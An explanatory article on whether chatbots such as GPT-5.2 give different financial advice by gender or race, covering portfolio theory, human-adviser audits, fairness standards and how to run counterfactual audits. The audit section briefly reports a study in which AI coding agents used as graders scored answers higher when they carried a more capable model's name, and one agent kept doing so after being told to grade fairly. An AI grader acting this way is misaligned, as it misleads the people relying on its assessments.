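# Do Language Models Give Different Financial Advice to Different Groups of People?

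## How chatbots give financial advice and learn who is asking

Millions of people now ask chatbots such as ChatGPT how much to save, what to invest in and whether they can afford to borrow. Economists and computer scientists have begun to check whether the answers depend on the person's gender, race, age or class. The simplest check is to send a chatbot the same question twice, changing one detail about the person asking.

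Suppose a 26-year-old who earns $68,810 a year and has $24,380 saved asks a chatbot where to put money now that interest rates are falling. Two versions of the question are identical except that one ends with "I am a man" and the other with "I am a woman". If the chatbot suggests putting 70% of new savings into stock funds for the man and 60% for the woman, the stated gender alone has changed the advice. For someone who saves $17,845 a year, that is about $1,785 less in stocks each year. The answers could also differ in other ways, such as a bigger cash reserve, a more expensive fund, or a warning about losses that only one of them includes.

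The 60% is invented, but most of the other details come from *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked ordinary Americans to write requests for advice, swapped in the ages and amounts of simulated people, and sent the edited requests to OpenAI's model GPT-5.2. The 26-year-old is one of these simulated people, and the model's advice amounted to putting roughly 70% of new savings in stock funds. In another part of the study, the researchers added labels such as "I am a man" to prompts that had not revealed the writer's gender, and the model recommended somewhat more stock to men.

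### What the advice consists of

GPT-5.2 told the 26-year-old to keep an emergency fund, invest 15–25% of gross pay automatically, and put long-term money into cheap, broad index funds. It also said to move $300–600 a month into a separate account for fun, because the person who wrote the original prompt had complained that spending was hard. Advice in this form is hard to compare across people, so Choukhmane and colleagues had a second, smaller model turn it into dollar amounts. In this case, the advice became to spend $44,378 of the year's after-tax income, put $12,445 into stock funds, and put $5,400 into bonds.

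A stock is a share of ownership in a company, and its price can swing widely. A bond is a loan to a government or a company. It pays interest, and its price usually swings less. An index fund holds small pieces of hundreds or thousands of companies, so the failure of any one has little effect on the fund. Advisers call spreading money this way diversification.

The usual measure of risk in financial advice is the equity share, the percentage of a portfolio in stocks or stock funds. The 26-year-old started with $6,442 in stock funds out of $24,380, an equity share of 26%. The recommended contributions would raise it to 45%, before any gains or losses. Over whole simulated lifetimes, the equity share implied by GPT-5.2's advice averaged around 65% and declined after about age 45.

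In this research, gaps in equity share are in percentage points (pp), the difference between two percentages, while gaps in final wealth are in per cent. For example, an equity share of 60% is 2 pp higher than one of 58%, but 3.4% larger.

Risk tolerance is how much possible loss a person is willing to accept for a higher expected return. Human advisers commonly measure it with a questionnaire. In conversation, people reveal it through remarks like "I can afford to lose some money" or "I want to buy something that is safe", both from scripts in a study of human advisers described below. Emergency savings are cash or near-cash kept for a lost job or a large unexpected bill, usually counted in months of essential spending. GPT-5.2's figure for the 26-year-old was three to six months. Choukhmane and colleagues found that 84% of the model's answers mentioned ready cash, though only 6% of the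 prompts did.

### Why there is no rule to look up

A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. Its developers then train it on examples of good answers and ratings of answers, so that it responds to a question instead of continuing it. A chatbot is a language model that people use through a chat window.

Robo-advisers are an older kind of automated online advice service. Unlike with chatbots, users typically answer a fixed set of questions (age, goal, time horizon, risk tolerance), and the service assigns a portfolio using a formula its owners wrote in advance. Anyone with access to the formula can check whether gender is one of its inputs. A regulated firm is also generally responsible for the advice, while the law on chatbots is less settled.

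A language model takes the whole conversation as input. No formula excludes gender from the calculation, although nobody at OpenAI wrote a rule that gives women fewer stocks. Any phrase may shift the answer, often for good reason. For example, GPT-5.2 recommended more saving and less investment in stocks when prompts mentioned uncertainty about the economy, as economic theory would suggest. Most chatbots also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different portfolios on different tries.

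People often leave out details that an adviser would need. The survey respondents described their finances in 43 words on average, and only 34% of those descriptions contained a dollar amount. A robo-adviser can require customers to fill in a form before it continues, but a chatbot will usually answer anyway, using assumptions it may not state. Those assumptions could rest partly on a person's apparent gender or class. Interviewed in Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*, Taha Choukhmane gave two possible explanations for advice that changes when only the gender label does. The model may be making reasonable inferences about how men's and women's circumstances differ, or it may have picked up biases from its training data. Choukhmane added that such inferences would be easier to accept if the model told users about them.

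General-purpose models also lack the robo-adviser's narrow purpose. Their developers did not optimize them to improve household finances, and Choukhmane and colleagues thought they might simply tell people what they wanted to hear. GPT-5.2 mostly did not do this. Its advice would have moved most respondents closer to textbook principles, so the advice being examined for unequal treatment is, on average, fairly good.

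### How identity reaches the model

A chatbot learns who is asking most directly when the user says so in the question, with a phrase such as "I am a woman" or "as a Black man of 40". Researchers like these statements because they leave no doubt about what the model received, but many real questions don't include them.

More often, users reveal who they are indirectly. A name at the foot of a pasted email or the top of an uploaded payslip suggests gender and often ethnicity. Spelling and grammar can point to a dialect, such as African American English, or to someone writing in a second language. Occupation is a clue to income and, for a nurse or a roofer, to gender as well. A postcode in a segregated city reveals a good deal about race and wealth. The choice of subject can also be a clue. According to Vereckey, women in the survey were more likely to use words such as "family" and "grocery",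 while men were more likely to use "strategy" and "crypto". Any such signal, intended or not, is an identity cue.

Some cues come from outside the question. Several chatbots store notes from earlier conversations and add them to the model's input later, so a user who mentioned a pregnancy in March may get pension advice in June from a model whose input still includes that fact. A bank that builds an assistant on a language model can also add the customer's profile to the input, with age, address, marital status and salary. In both cases, the user may not know what information the model has received, which makes it hard to leave out.

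The study of GPT-5.2 involved neither of these. Choukhmane and colleagues told respondents to assume that the model had no prior information about them, and the model had no memory of earlier requests when it answered each simulated one, so the results describe advice to a stranger. A chatbot that has stored a year of someone's conversations has far more information about both their finances and their identity, and it is unclear which would affect its advice more.

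### How many people ask

Around half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom use these tools for financial guidance, according to Choukhmane and colleagues, who cite 2025 surveys by Lloyds Banking Group, a British bank, and J.D. Power, an American market-research company. In their own American sample, 48% had turned to an AI tool for help with money during the previous three months. Those users asked most often about saving and investing (49% each), followed by budgeting (42%) and general financial education (35%). ChatGPT was the most popular tool. The sample came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay, and its members are probably more comfortable with new software than the general public.

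An earlier survey found less enthusiasm, though it asked about interest and not use. *Retirement Savers and AI Advice* (Ortiz, April 2026) analysed the 2024 National Financial Capability Study from the FINRA Foundation, an American investor-education body. About one respondent in five was interested in financial advice from AI, and about as many said they did not know. Among people with retirement savings, interest was higher for the young, men and non-white respondents, but did not differ by income. It was also higher for those with heavy debts and those who could not answer basic questions about inflation, compound interest and diversification. Ortiz notes that some of these savers may be unable to find or afford a human adviser, and are also less able to absorb a loss if the advice is bad.

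### What human advisers do

Choukhmane and colleagues note, citing a 2025 Gallup survey, that more people may already turn to AI for guidance than to a human adviser. Human advisers are therefore the natural comparison, and researchers have tested them for longer.

For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors posing as clients to meet financial advisers, and varied the portfolio each auditor presented. Some portfolios chased recent high returns, a habit that benefits advisers financially. Others held stock in the client's own employer or very cheap index funds, which ran against the adviser's interests. Advisers encouraged the return-chasing and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even on clients who already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio. Although the audit was not designed to compare men with women, *Do Women Receive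 Worse Financial Advice?* (Bhattacharya, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a difference it found: advisers discouraged women from buying actively managed or international funds and encouraged them to hold more liquid assets. Steering women away from active funds may have benefited them, since those funds cost more.

Bhattacharya and colleagues designed their own audit around gender. In 2018 and 2019 they sent men and women to 65 advisory firms in Hong Kong, which produced 463 usable visits. All the auditors gave the same investment goal, amount and time horizon. Each also played a scripted role, with high or low risk tolerance, high or low confidence, and plans to retire at home or abroad. Equal numbers of men and women played each role. The researchers counted advice as undiversified if the adviser recommended only individual risky securities. Such advice is poor for anybody, whatever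 their risk tolerance, because the extra risk brings no extra expected return.

At securities firms, which earn most of their income from trading commissions, men got undiversified advice in 39.3% of visits and women in 42.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. At financial planning firms, which sell a wider range of products, the figures were 13.5% for men and 36.8% for women, but these come from only 75 visits (5 of 37 by men and 14 of 38 by women). The auditors also differed in ways the script did not control, as the women were on average three years older, less educated and less wealthy than the men. However, the gap at planning firms grew to 29 percentage points when the researchers adjusted for age, education, wealth and trading experience.

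Bhattacharya and colleagues prefer an explanation that combines commissions with statistical discrimination, which means treating a person according to the average of their group. Single stocks can earn an adviser more than one diversified fund does, but a knowledgeable client will notice the bad advice and leave. An adviser who assumes that women know less about finance sees less risk in giving a woman bad advice. They argue that plain dislike of female clients should have shown up at both types of firm. That argument depends on the difference between the gaps at the two types of firm, which is about 20 pp with a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of roughly 11 if the samples are treated as independent, so the evidence is only suggestive. The explanation also applies only partly to chatbots, because a language model earns no commission on a trade but could have absorbed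 the assumption that women know less about finance.

Bad advice to women meant higher costs in Germany, while in Hong Kong it meant too much risk of the wrong kind. *Gender Differences in Financial Advice* (Bucher-Koenen, Hackethal and colleagues, 2025) used the records of about 27,000 real meetings at a large bank and found that advisers were more likely to recommend the bank's own expensive mixed funds to women, and more likely to give men a rebate on the sales fee. In the raw figures, given in the paper's *Supplemental Appendix*, advisers recommended the in-house funds in 75.7% of meetings with women and 66.8% of meetings with men. They gave rebates on 30.2% of recommendations to women and 33.1% of recommendations to men. The funds they recommended to women had an average equity share of 42.8%, against 49.6% for men.

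The clients were real and unscripted, so the men and women differed in more than gender. Only 10% of the women were in the bank's highest category of risk tolerance, against 21% of the men, which must account for some of the gap in equity share. The researchers therefore controlled for risk tolerance, age, wealth, marital status, employment, length of time with the bank, the month of the meeting and the individual adviser. For rebates, they also compared sales of the same fund. With these controls, the gap in recommendations of in-house funds among single clients was 3.0 percentage points, a third of the raw gap for all clients, and the gap in rebates was 2.3 points. Before any adjustment, the funds recommended to women had running costs of 1.91% a year and those recommended to men 1.87%, a modest difference of about €40 a year on €100,000.

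*Gender differences in financial advice*, the 2021 working paper behind the article, adds that women with more financial aptitude turned down recommendations more often, while men with more aptitude did not. This fits the idea that advisers tailored their advice to an average woman and sometimes misjudged the individual client. Bucher-Koenen and colleagues also asked 331 German advisers how many of seven finance questions their clients would answer correctly. The advisers guessed 3.62 for men and 3.45 for women. In a separate experiment, 539 advisers rated ten client profiles, in five pairs that differed only in gender. One group of advisers could see the client's gender from a computer-generated portrait. The advisers then rated some of the profiles again with each client's actual test score and confidence added, so that the researchers could test whether facts about the individual replaced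 assumptions based on gender.

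## When a person's group may rightly change the advice

Giving a man and a woman different advice is unfair only if the same advice would have suited both. Judging this requires a theory of how much stock a person should hold. Economists have had one since 1969, and sex and race are not among its variables.

### Merton's formula

The American economist Robert Merton derived the rule for someone who lives off savings and has no pay still to come:

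equity share = expected excess return ÷ (risk aversion × variance)

The expected excess return is how much more stocks earn than a safe investment in an average year. Variance measures how widely stock returns swing from year to year. It is the square of volatility, the standard deviation of those returns. Risk aversion measures how much a person dislikes swings in what they can spend. Merton's rule assumes it is the same whether the person is rich or poor, so only percentage gains and losses matter.

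To see what the number means, suppose a coin toss decides whether someone's income will be $50,000 or $100,000 a year. A person with a risk aversion of 2 would give up the gamble for as little as a guaranteed $66,667, well below the average of $75,000. A person with a risk aversion of 2.06 would give it up for $66,441, a difference so small that few people could say which of the two values describes them.

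With an excess return of 4% a year and a volatility of 18% (a variance of 0.18 × 0.18 = 0.0324), the equity share at a risk aversion of 2 is 0.04 ÷ (2 × 0.0324), or 61.7%. At 2.06 it is 59.9%. An assumed difference of 3% in risk aversion, worth about $225 in the coin toss, therefore changes the advised equity share by 1.8 pp. *The Worth of a “Wo”* (Foltyn and Olsson, 2026) found the same average gap between the advice 33 language models gave to a "man" and to a "woman". The calculation shows what difference in risk aversion would justify that gap, not that the models treat women as 3% more risk averse.

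The 61.7% figure deserves little weight because it depends on the assumed risk aversion, return and volatility. *What Drives Investors' Portfolio Choices?* (Choukhmane and de Silva, 2024) estimated a risk aversion of 2.5 from the choices of American retirement savers, which would lower the share to 49%. The lecture notes *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)* use an excess return of 8% and a volatility of 20%, both from past American data, and with those numbers a person with a risk aversion of 2 should hold only stocks. But whatever the return and volatility, someone who is 3% more risk averse should have an equity share about 2.9% smaller, a difference of 0.9 pp for a person whose share is 30%.

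### Pay still to come

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice have years of pay ahead of them, and that pay is part of their wealth. Secure pay is like interest on a bond, so a person who expects a lot of it in effect already owns a large bond and can put more of their savings into stocks. Merton (1971) extended the rule to include future pay by multiplying the equity share by 1 + H/W, where W is savings and H is human capital, the value today of all future pay and pension.

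In practice, pay is not secure, and it was unclear how far the adjustment would still hold. Choi, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Practical Finance*, solved the full problem by computer for 5,103 combinations of assumptions about pay, returns and risk aversion. They then looked for interest rates for discounting future pay that would make the simple formula match the computer's answers. The match was very close. A person who followed the formula would lose, on average, the equivalent of 0.06% of lifetime spending, compared with 2% under the popular rule of holding 100 minus your age in stocks.

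Choi and colleagues give the example of a 55-year-old with $1 million in savings who expects to earn $100,000 a year through age 66 and then draw a pension of $40,000 a year. They assume that she has a high risk aversion of 7 and that stocks will do much worse than in the past, so without future pay or a pension she should hold only 15.5% of her savings in stocks. Her future pay and pension are worth $924,805 today, which makes her total wealth 1.92 times her savings. Multiplying 15.5% by 1.92 gives 30%, while the exact answer is 33%.

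Several of the facts that advisers ask about directly affect this calculation. Age is one, because a younger person has more income still to come. Age alone makes no difference under Merton's original rule, which gives a 30-year-old and a 70-year-old the same share in stocks if they are equally risk averse. Choi and colleagues compare two pensioners who each have savings of ten times their yearly benefit, and find that the 75-year-old should hold 44% in stocks and the 99-year-old 17%.

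The time horizon works in a similar way, since people can make up a loss from their pay only if they earn enough before they need the money. Savers seem to agree. In the survey behind *What Matters to Individual Investors?*, 48% of employed respondents called the time left until retirement very or extremely important to how much they held in stocks, and 36% of all respondents said the same about the time until a large expense.

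Job security affects how much future pay is worth. A lasting pay cut does far more damage than one bad year, and Choi and colleagues found that the discount rate on future pay should rise with the risk of lasting changes but hardly at all with the risk of temporary ones. Someone whose pay rises and falls with the stock market should hold even less stock, because their job already exposes them to it. Dependants also affect the advice, because a parent cannot cut the spending they require. If the 55-year-old had committed $200,000 to her children's education, subtracting it from her total wealth as a debt could lower her equity share from 30% to 27%.

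Two people with the same savings, prospects, commitments and risk aversion get the same answer from the formula, whatever their sex or race. An adviser could use sex or race only to guess at one of those inputs when the client hasn't supplied it. The exceptions are cases where the law treats groups differently. In Poland, for instance, women can draw the state pension from 60 and men from 65, so a pension plan that ignored sex would be wrong.

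With race, it is unclear whether a guess should raise or lower the equity share. If members of a group have less saved for the same pay, the formula gives them a higher share, because future pay makes up more of their wealth. If they also face a greater risk of losing their jobs for good, that lowers the share. There is much less reason to guess when a user has already stated both pay and savings.

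Future pay also complicates the example of 61.7% and 59.9%. Anyone whose future pay is worth more than 67% of their savings should hold only stocks, whether their risk aversion is 2 or 2.06, so for most young workers that 3% difference in risk aversion would not justify different advice. Choi and colleagues left out risk aversion values below 4 because even at 4, the best stock share was very often 100%. Chatbots' advice implies more caution than that. Choukhmane and colleagues estimated that a risk aversion of 5.3 best fits GPT-5.2's recommendations once future pay is counted. At that level, a 3% difference would again change the advice, at least for people whose best stock share is below 100%.

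The harm from a 1.8 pp gap depends on the same point. On savings of $100,000, the gap lowers expected returns by about $72 a year. But a woman advised to hold 59.9% in stocks also bears less risk, so if 61.7% was the right share for her, she is worse off by only about $1 a year under the formula. If her future pay is worth as much as her savings, she should hold only stocks, and moving her even further from that costs her about $36 a year. Studies that report only the difference in final wealth will make the harm look larger than either figure, because they leave out the value of the lower risk.

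### The best case for using sex

An adviser who knows little about a client except that she is a woman has three respectable reasons to let that affect the advice: women live longer on average, they more often interrupt their careers, and they may be less willing to take risks.

Women live longer on average, so they can expect more years of pension payments. These payments count as human capital. Someone who expects more of them should hold more stock than someone who expects fewer, for the same reason that a 75-year-old should hold more than a 99-year-old. Munk, in a paper on how portfolios should change over a lifetime, explains how to include the risk of death in a simple formula for human capital. A longer life also means savings must last longer, which is a reason to save more. Women's longevity is therefore no reason to recommend less stock to them, and if anything is a reason to recommend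 more.

A career break can raise or lower a person's best equity share, depending on when it happens. If the 55-year-old in the example expected 20% less future pay and pension, her best equity share would fall from 30% to 27%. If a past break had left her with 20% less in savings but the same prospects, it would rise to 33%. Lower pay doesn't change the share if savings are lower in the same proportion. An adviser who assumes that a woman has a career break therefore still doesn't know which way to adjust the advice until she says when the break was or will be.

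Researchers have studied risk tolerance far more, and they disagree more about it. In their 2009 review, *Gender Differences in Preferences*, the economists Rachel Croson and Uri Gneezy concluded that women are more risk averse than men. In *Are Women Really More Risk-Averse than Men?*, Nelson (2012) used data from 28 published articles to calculate how large the differences were and how much the two sexes overlapped. The results were much more mixed than Croson and Gneezy's conclusion suggests.

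Filippin and Crosetto (2016), in *A Reconsideration of Gender Differences in Risk Attitudes*, objected that Croson and Gneezy had relied on only ten studies, and suspected that finding a gender difference depended on the test used. Much of the evidence for a difference came from two tests in which women are clearly more cautious than men. In the Investment Game, people divide a sum between a safe account and a gamble that is equally likely to return two and a half times the stake or nothing. In a test by Catherine Eckel and Philip Grossman, people pick one of five coin-toss gambles, ranging from a guaranteed $16 to an even chance of $48 or nothing.

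In the most widely cited test, by Charles Holt and Susan Laury, people choose ten times between a safer gamble, which pays $2 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or 10 cents. The chance of winning the higher prize in each gamble rises from 10% to 100% over the ten choices. The more often someone picks the safer gamble, the more risk averse they are. Researchers had used the test in many experiments but seldom reported results by sex, so Filippin and Crosetto asked them for their data and obtained it for 54 published studies covering more than 7,000 people.

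Only five of the 54 studies showed a significant difference between men and women. In 12, men were more cautious on average, though never significantly. Small studies often miss small differences, so Filippin and Crosetto also pooled the data for the 5,807 people whose choices were consistent. Women picked the safer gamble 5.78 times on average and men 5.46 times. The difference was clearly not due to chance, but it was tiny, at 0.17 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 in the other two tests. With a difference of 0.17, a randomly chosen woman would be more cautious than a randomly chosen man 54.8% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference. With a difference of 0.55, she would be more cautious about 65% of the time.

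This reply is strong against the general claim but weaker when applied to financial advice. The two tests with the larger gap both include a completely safe option, and IZA World of Labor's *Gender differences in risk attitudes*, an updated overview of the research, confirms that differences seem to emerge when there is one. Dividing money between cash and stocks also involves a safe option, so the larger gap may be the relevant one. But a preference for certainty may not be the same as the dislike of swings that Merton's formula describes.

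Published research may also exaggerate gender differences. *A Feminist Review of Behavioral Economic Research on Gender Differences* covers 208 articles, only some of which gave enough statistical detail to calculate the size of a difference. Those articles yielded 81 studies, many of which interpreted the size poorly. The review warns that reporting differences for their own sake encourages publication bias. The IZA overview says the evidence for sex differences in risk taking is weaker than people's belief in them.

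Laboratory experiments support a small average difference in caution between women and men, but not any particular gap in equity share. Filippin and Crosetto estimated that women's risk aversion was 0.04 to 0.09 higher than men's, depending on how they modelled people's mistakes. Adding that difference to a base risk aversion of 2 would justify a gap of 1.2 to 2.7 pp. But the men's estimates were only 0.19 to 0.44, because people take more risks over a few dollars than over their life savings. As a percentage, women's risk aversion was 9% to 48% higher, which would justify a gap of 5 to 20 pp. Nobody knows which conversion is right, if either is.

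### How individual facts replace group averages

Suppose risk aversion averages 2.0 among men and 2.2 among women, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The difference is a fifth of a standard deviation, close to what Filippin and Crosetto found. An adviser who knew only the client's sex would recommend 61.7% in stocks to a man and 56.1% to a woman, a gap of 5.6 percentage points.

Now suppose the adviser gives each client a questionnaire whose scores scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best estimate is then a weighted average of the client's own score and the group's average. The weight on the score is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance and the error variance, which is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. The weight on the group average is the remaining 0.2. For a man and a woman with the same score, the estimates therefore differ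 by 0.2 times the original difference of 0.2, or 0.04. If both scored 2.1, the gap in equity share falls to 1.1 percentage points.

| What the adviser has besides the client's sex | Weight on the group average | Difference in estimated risk aversion | Gap in equity share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0.20 | 5.6 pp |
| A poor questionnaire (error of 1) | 50% | 0.10 | 2.8 pp |
| A better questionnaire (error of 0.5) | 20% | 0.04 | 1.1 pp |
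| Two of the better kind, with unrelated errors | 11% | 0.02 | 0.6 pp |

The result depends on how far apart the groups are. If women's average were 2.55, which would match the gap of 0.55 standard deviations in the other two tests, the better questionnaire would still leave a gap of about 3 percentage points.

The same numbers show that an adviser learns little about risk aversion from a client's sex. Sex explains 1% of the variance across all clients, while the better questionnaire explains 80%. Even with the wider gap between the groups, sex explains only 7%.

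If an adviser reasons perfectly, the gap between its advice to different groups will therefore shrink as it learns more about each client, but won't close completely while that information contains errors. Foltyn and Olsson found a similar pattern in language models, where richer information about the investor reduced the gap without eliminating it. A model relying on a crude stereotype could produce the same pattern, because the group label has less influence in a longer prompt. Telling the two apart requires checking whether the advice implies the true difference between groups, and whether the gap disappears when the prompt establishes the fact that the label only suggested.

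### Inference, stereotype and request

The adviser with the questionnaire practises the most defensible form of statistical discrimination. The adviser has a true belief about the group but incomplete information about the client, and uses the group average only to fill in what is missing. This makes the advice slightly better on average, but slightly worse for risk-tolerant women and cautious men.

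Advice based on a mistaken stereotype can look the same as advice that rightly takes a client's group into account. The stereotype may be false, it may exaggerate a real difference, or the adviser may keep applying it after the client has supplied the facts. Researchers have had a rare chance to distinguish these cases by studying human advisers. *Gender Differences in Pension Investment* (Curi, Dibiasi and colleagues, 2026) studied advisers at four Italian pension funds. The advisers are publicly funded and earn fixed fees, so commissions could not explain any bias. They read descriptions of a 25-year-old client that were identical except for gender, and were 22 percentage points less likely to recommend a stock-oriented fund for the woman.

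If the gap were due to statistical discrimination, the advisers should have believed that female clients differed in some relevant way. But they told Curi and colleagues that they saw no meaningful difference in financial knowledge or attitude to risk. The gap remained after accounting for each adviser's beliefs, and the funds' records did not show that women had shorter investment horizons.

The researchers then told half of the advisers that an earlier study had found a gender bias in such recommendations. These advisers showed no gender gap with their second client, while the others still did. After the survey, the researchers told everyone. Over the next five months, the gender gap in the choices of real clients was about 60% smaller than in the five months before, and there had been no such drop in previous years.

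Curi and colleagues conclude that the advisers were applying an unconscious stereotype. The gap disappeared after the advisers learned about the bias, but this is not decisive. They then knew what the researchers hoped to see, and an adviser making an accurate inference might have dropped it under the same pressure. The advisers' statements about their clients are better evidence, though they may have been guarded there too. Still, an adviser who sincerely thinks that men and women are equally willing to take risks cannot be inferring a client's willingness from a difference between the average man and the average woman.

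A model may also tailor its advice to a person's group when the person asks it to. In many countries women retire with smaller pensions than men, and a woman may ask a chatbot what she can do about this gap. Her question makes her sex relevant, so an answer that ignored it would be useless. A good answer would explain how lower pay, career breaks and part-time work reduce a pension, ask which of them apply to her, and check whether she can make up missed contributions. The model still should not assume that she is timid or knows little about investing. A simple way to check the answer is to have a man ask the same question on behalf of his wife, with the same facts. The advice should be the same, because the tailoring should depend on the question and not on the sex of the person who typed it.

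### Four standards

People who agree on all of this can still disagree about what a chatbot owes its users. Suppose a prompt gives age, pay and savings but not risk tolerance, and the model recommends 61.7% in stocks when the prompt contains "man" and 59.9% when it contains "woman". Whether that difference is acceptable depends on which of four standards one applies.

The strictest standard requires the same advice whatever a person's identity, so the 1.8 pp gap violates it. Its great advantage is that anyone can check it by changing one word and comparing the answers, without first settling how much stock a person should hold. It also protects users from guesses they cannot see or correct. Supporters can accept that groups differ on average. They can argue that knowing a client's sex provides only about 1% of what there is to know about the client's risk aversion, and that a rule with no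 loopholes is worth losing that little information.

Advice can be the same for every group and still be bad. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the SAFE research institute in Frankfurt, gave leading models the same portfolio problem for 21 countries, each in its own language. The advice was nearly uniform, even though the explanations referred to local conditions, and the models did not account for the household's other assets and debts when the prompt stated them. Such a model could pass any test of equal treatment because it leaves out facts that should affect the advice. A rule requiring identical advice would also, if applied literally, forbid a correct answer about Polish pensions.

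A less strict standard requires identical advice only when the financial facts are equal. *Generative AI as an Investment Advisor* (2026), a study from Bond University in Australia, sorts nine facts about an investor on this principle. Risk tolerance, time horizon, goal and income should affect the advice. Age, marital status and dependants, and type of employment may matter where they affect which products are suitable. Gender and ethnicity should not affect the advice once the other facts are known. This sorting fits the life-cycle theory closely, and the rules on suitable advice list many of the same facts. The standard lets average advice differ between men and women if their circumstances differ, as it should under the theory.

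But the standard is only as clear as the list of facts. Type of employment and marital status are clues to gender, so a model could use them to treat women differently and still meet the standard. Stated risk tolerance may also depend on whether a person has had advice. The advisers in the study by Curi and colleagues reported that clients usually arrive wanting a low-risk fund and move towards stocks after hearing advice, so a woman's stated caution may partly reflect a lack of advice. The standard is also least useful where it is most needed, in ordinary prompts that leave out many of the facts. In the example, the stated facts are equal, but the prompt omits the fact that matters.

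That gap in the facts leads to a third position, that a model may draw inferences from a person's group if they are accurate and it discloses them. The argument is that every answer to an incomplete question rests on some assumption, and an assumption based on evidence is better than one that isn't. Choukhmane comes close to this view in remarking that such inferences are easier to accept when the model tells users about them, although Choukhmane and colleagues also call gender a coarse signal. A woman who reads "I have assumed that you are slightly more cautious than average because you are a woman" can at least correct the assumption if it is wrong.

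On this view, a gap of 1.8 pp could be acceptable if women really are about 3% more risk averse and the answer says that it relied on this. Both conditions are hard to meet. Research on risk tolerance cannot establish a number that precise, so nobody could show that the inference was accurate. Disclosure leaves users to correct the advice, and those who know least about investing are the least likely to object. Better data would not answer the moral objection that a woman who is comfortable with risk gets worse advice because of what other women are like. Lending law also does not generally accept accuracy as an excuse for using a protected trait.

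The obvious alternative is to ask the person. A chatbot can ask about risk tolerance in one line, and in the calculation above a decent questionnaire reveals about 80 times as much as the client's sex. Asking treats the user as the authority on their own life, and it helps the cautious man as much as the bold woman. It also makes much of the dispute between the other standards unnecessary, because the model has less to infer. Under this standard both answers in the example are at fault, because the model should have asked before recommending either figure.

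But asking has difficulties too. Users who want a quick answer may ignore the question, and the model must then either make the same assumption about everyone or base one on the user's group. The wording of the question can also affect the answers. Filippin and Crosetto's comparison shows that a test with a safe option produces a gender gap about three times as large as a test without one. A chatbot that asked "Would you rather have a guaranteed return?" might well find women more cautious than one that asked them to choose between two risky funds, even though both would accurately record what users said.

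## How to test a model for different treatment

Applying any of these standards starts with measuring whether the advice changes when only the person's group changes. Researchers do this with a counterfactual audit, in which they send a model requests that differ only in an identity cue and compare the answers. The method comes from studies of job discrimination.

Many hiring audits sent pairs of trained testers, one White and one from a minority, to interview for the same job. Even carefully matched testers differed in other ways, and they knew what the study was looking for. In the audit of Hong Kong advisers, for example, the female auditors were older and less wealthy than the men. Written applications avoid both problems. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented résumés with White-sounding or African-American-sounding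 names to employers in Boston and Chicago. Applicants with White names had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and those with African-American names about 15. Because the names were assigned at random, only the names could explain the gap.

A language model is easier to audit than an employer because a tester can ask it the same question hundreds of times, at little cost, without earlier answers affecting later ones. However, the model may give a different answer each time, which complicates the audit.

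### One audit from start to finish

The researcher first writes a request that a real person might send, such as the 26-year-old's question in the opening example. A good audit includes one version that states the person's risk tolerance and one that leaves it out, to show how much of any gap in advice between groups comes from the model's guesses about risk tolerance.

The next step is to choose a cue to the user's identity. Foltyn and Olsson changed a single word, "man" or "woman". *Equal Access, Unequal Interaction* (2026) added a description of the user's age, gender and nationality to requests for advice. A name is less direct and brings its own problems of interpretation. It also helps to send a version with no cue, which shows whether the model raises the equity share for men or lowers it for women.

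Everything else must stay the same, including the instructions, the model version and the settings. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) even compared answers that shared a sampling seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Mistakes are still easy to make. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) asked five models to rate job applications from 1 to 5, and one rewording of the instructions seemed to lower the ratings of Black applicants by 0.32 points. This happened because their schedule had put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications, the difference was 0.01 points.

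The researcher then sends each version many times, always in a new conversation. *What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025) used 42 requests and 40 names, with 100 repeats of each combination, which gave 168,000 answers.

To compare the answers, the researcher has to turn them into numbers. Salinas and colleagues told the models to reply with only a number, which makes the answers easy to compare but is unlike most real conversations. Choukhmane and colleagues let GPT-5.2 answer in ordinary prose and gave a second model rules for converting it. These rules can change the results considerably. They take the midpoint of a range and apply it to after-tax pay, so for the 26-year-old, the advice to invest 15–25% of gross pay became 20% of $62,223, or $12,445. Using gross pay would have given $13,762. The rules also counted the $300–600 a month that GPT-5.2 had suggested setting aside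 for fun as savings in bonds, which at the midpoint of $450 a month comes to the $5,400 in bonds. If they had counted that money as spending, the share of new savings going into stocks would have been 100% instead of 70%.

Such rules cannot create a gap between identical answers. But if a model suggested a fun account more often to women, the audit would record a lower equity share for them even if the investment advice were the same.

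A model used to convert or grade the financial advice can also add its own bias. In *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents graded answers that all came from one model but were labelled with the names of different models. All the agents gave higher scores to answers labelled with the name of a more capable model. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex. Researchers should therefore hide the identity cue from the converting or grading model, and delete phrases such as "as a woman" from the advice before the model sees it.

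The last step is to compare the two groups' averages, usually for equity share. *The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (2026) lists other places where bias can appear that an audit of equity share alone could miss: the numbers the model assumes, the products it recommends, how it describes risk and how specific its advice is.

Reading the model's explanations cannot replace this comparison. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) found that models screening job applicants gave neutral-sounding reasons for decisions that depended on race or gender.

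### User personas, model personas and conjoint designs

The 26-year-old is a user persona, an invented person whom the model advises. Other experiments use a model persona, which gives the model itself an identity. For example, they tell the model that it is a 40-year-old woman and ask how it would invest $10,000. Its answer portrays how such a woman invests. A model could portray women as cautious, perhaps accurately, and still give women and men the same advice. Differences between the answers of model personas are therefore evidence of what the model associates with each group, but only indirect evidence of how it treats users.

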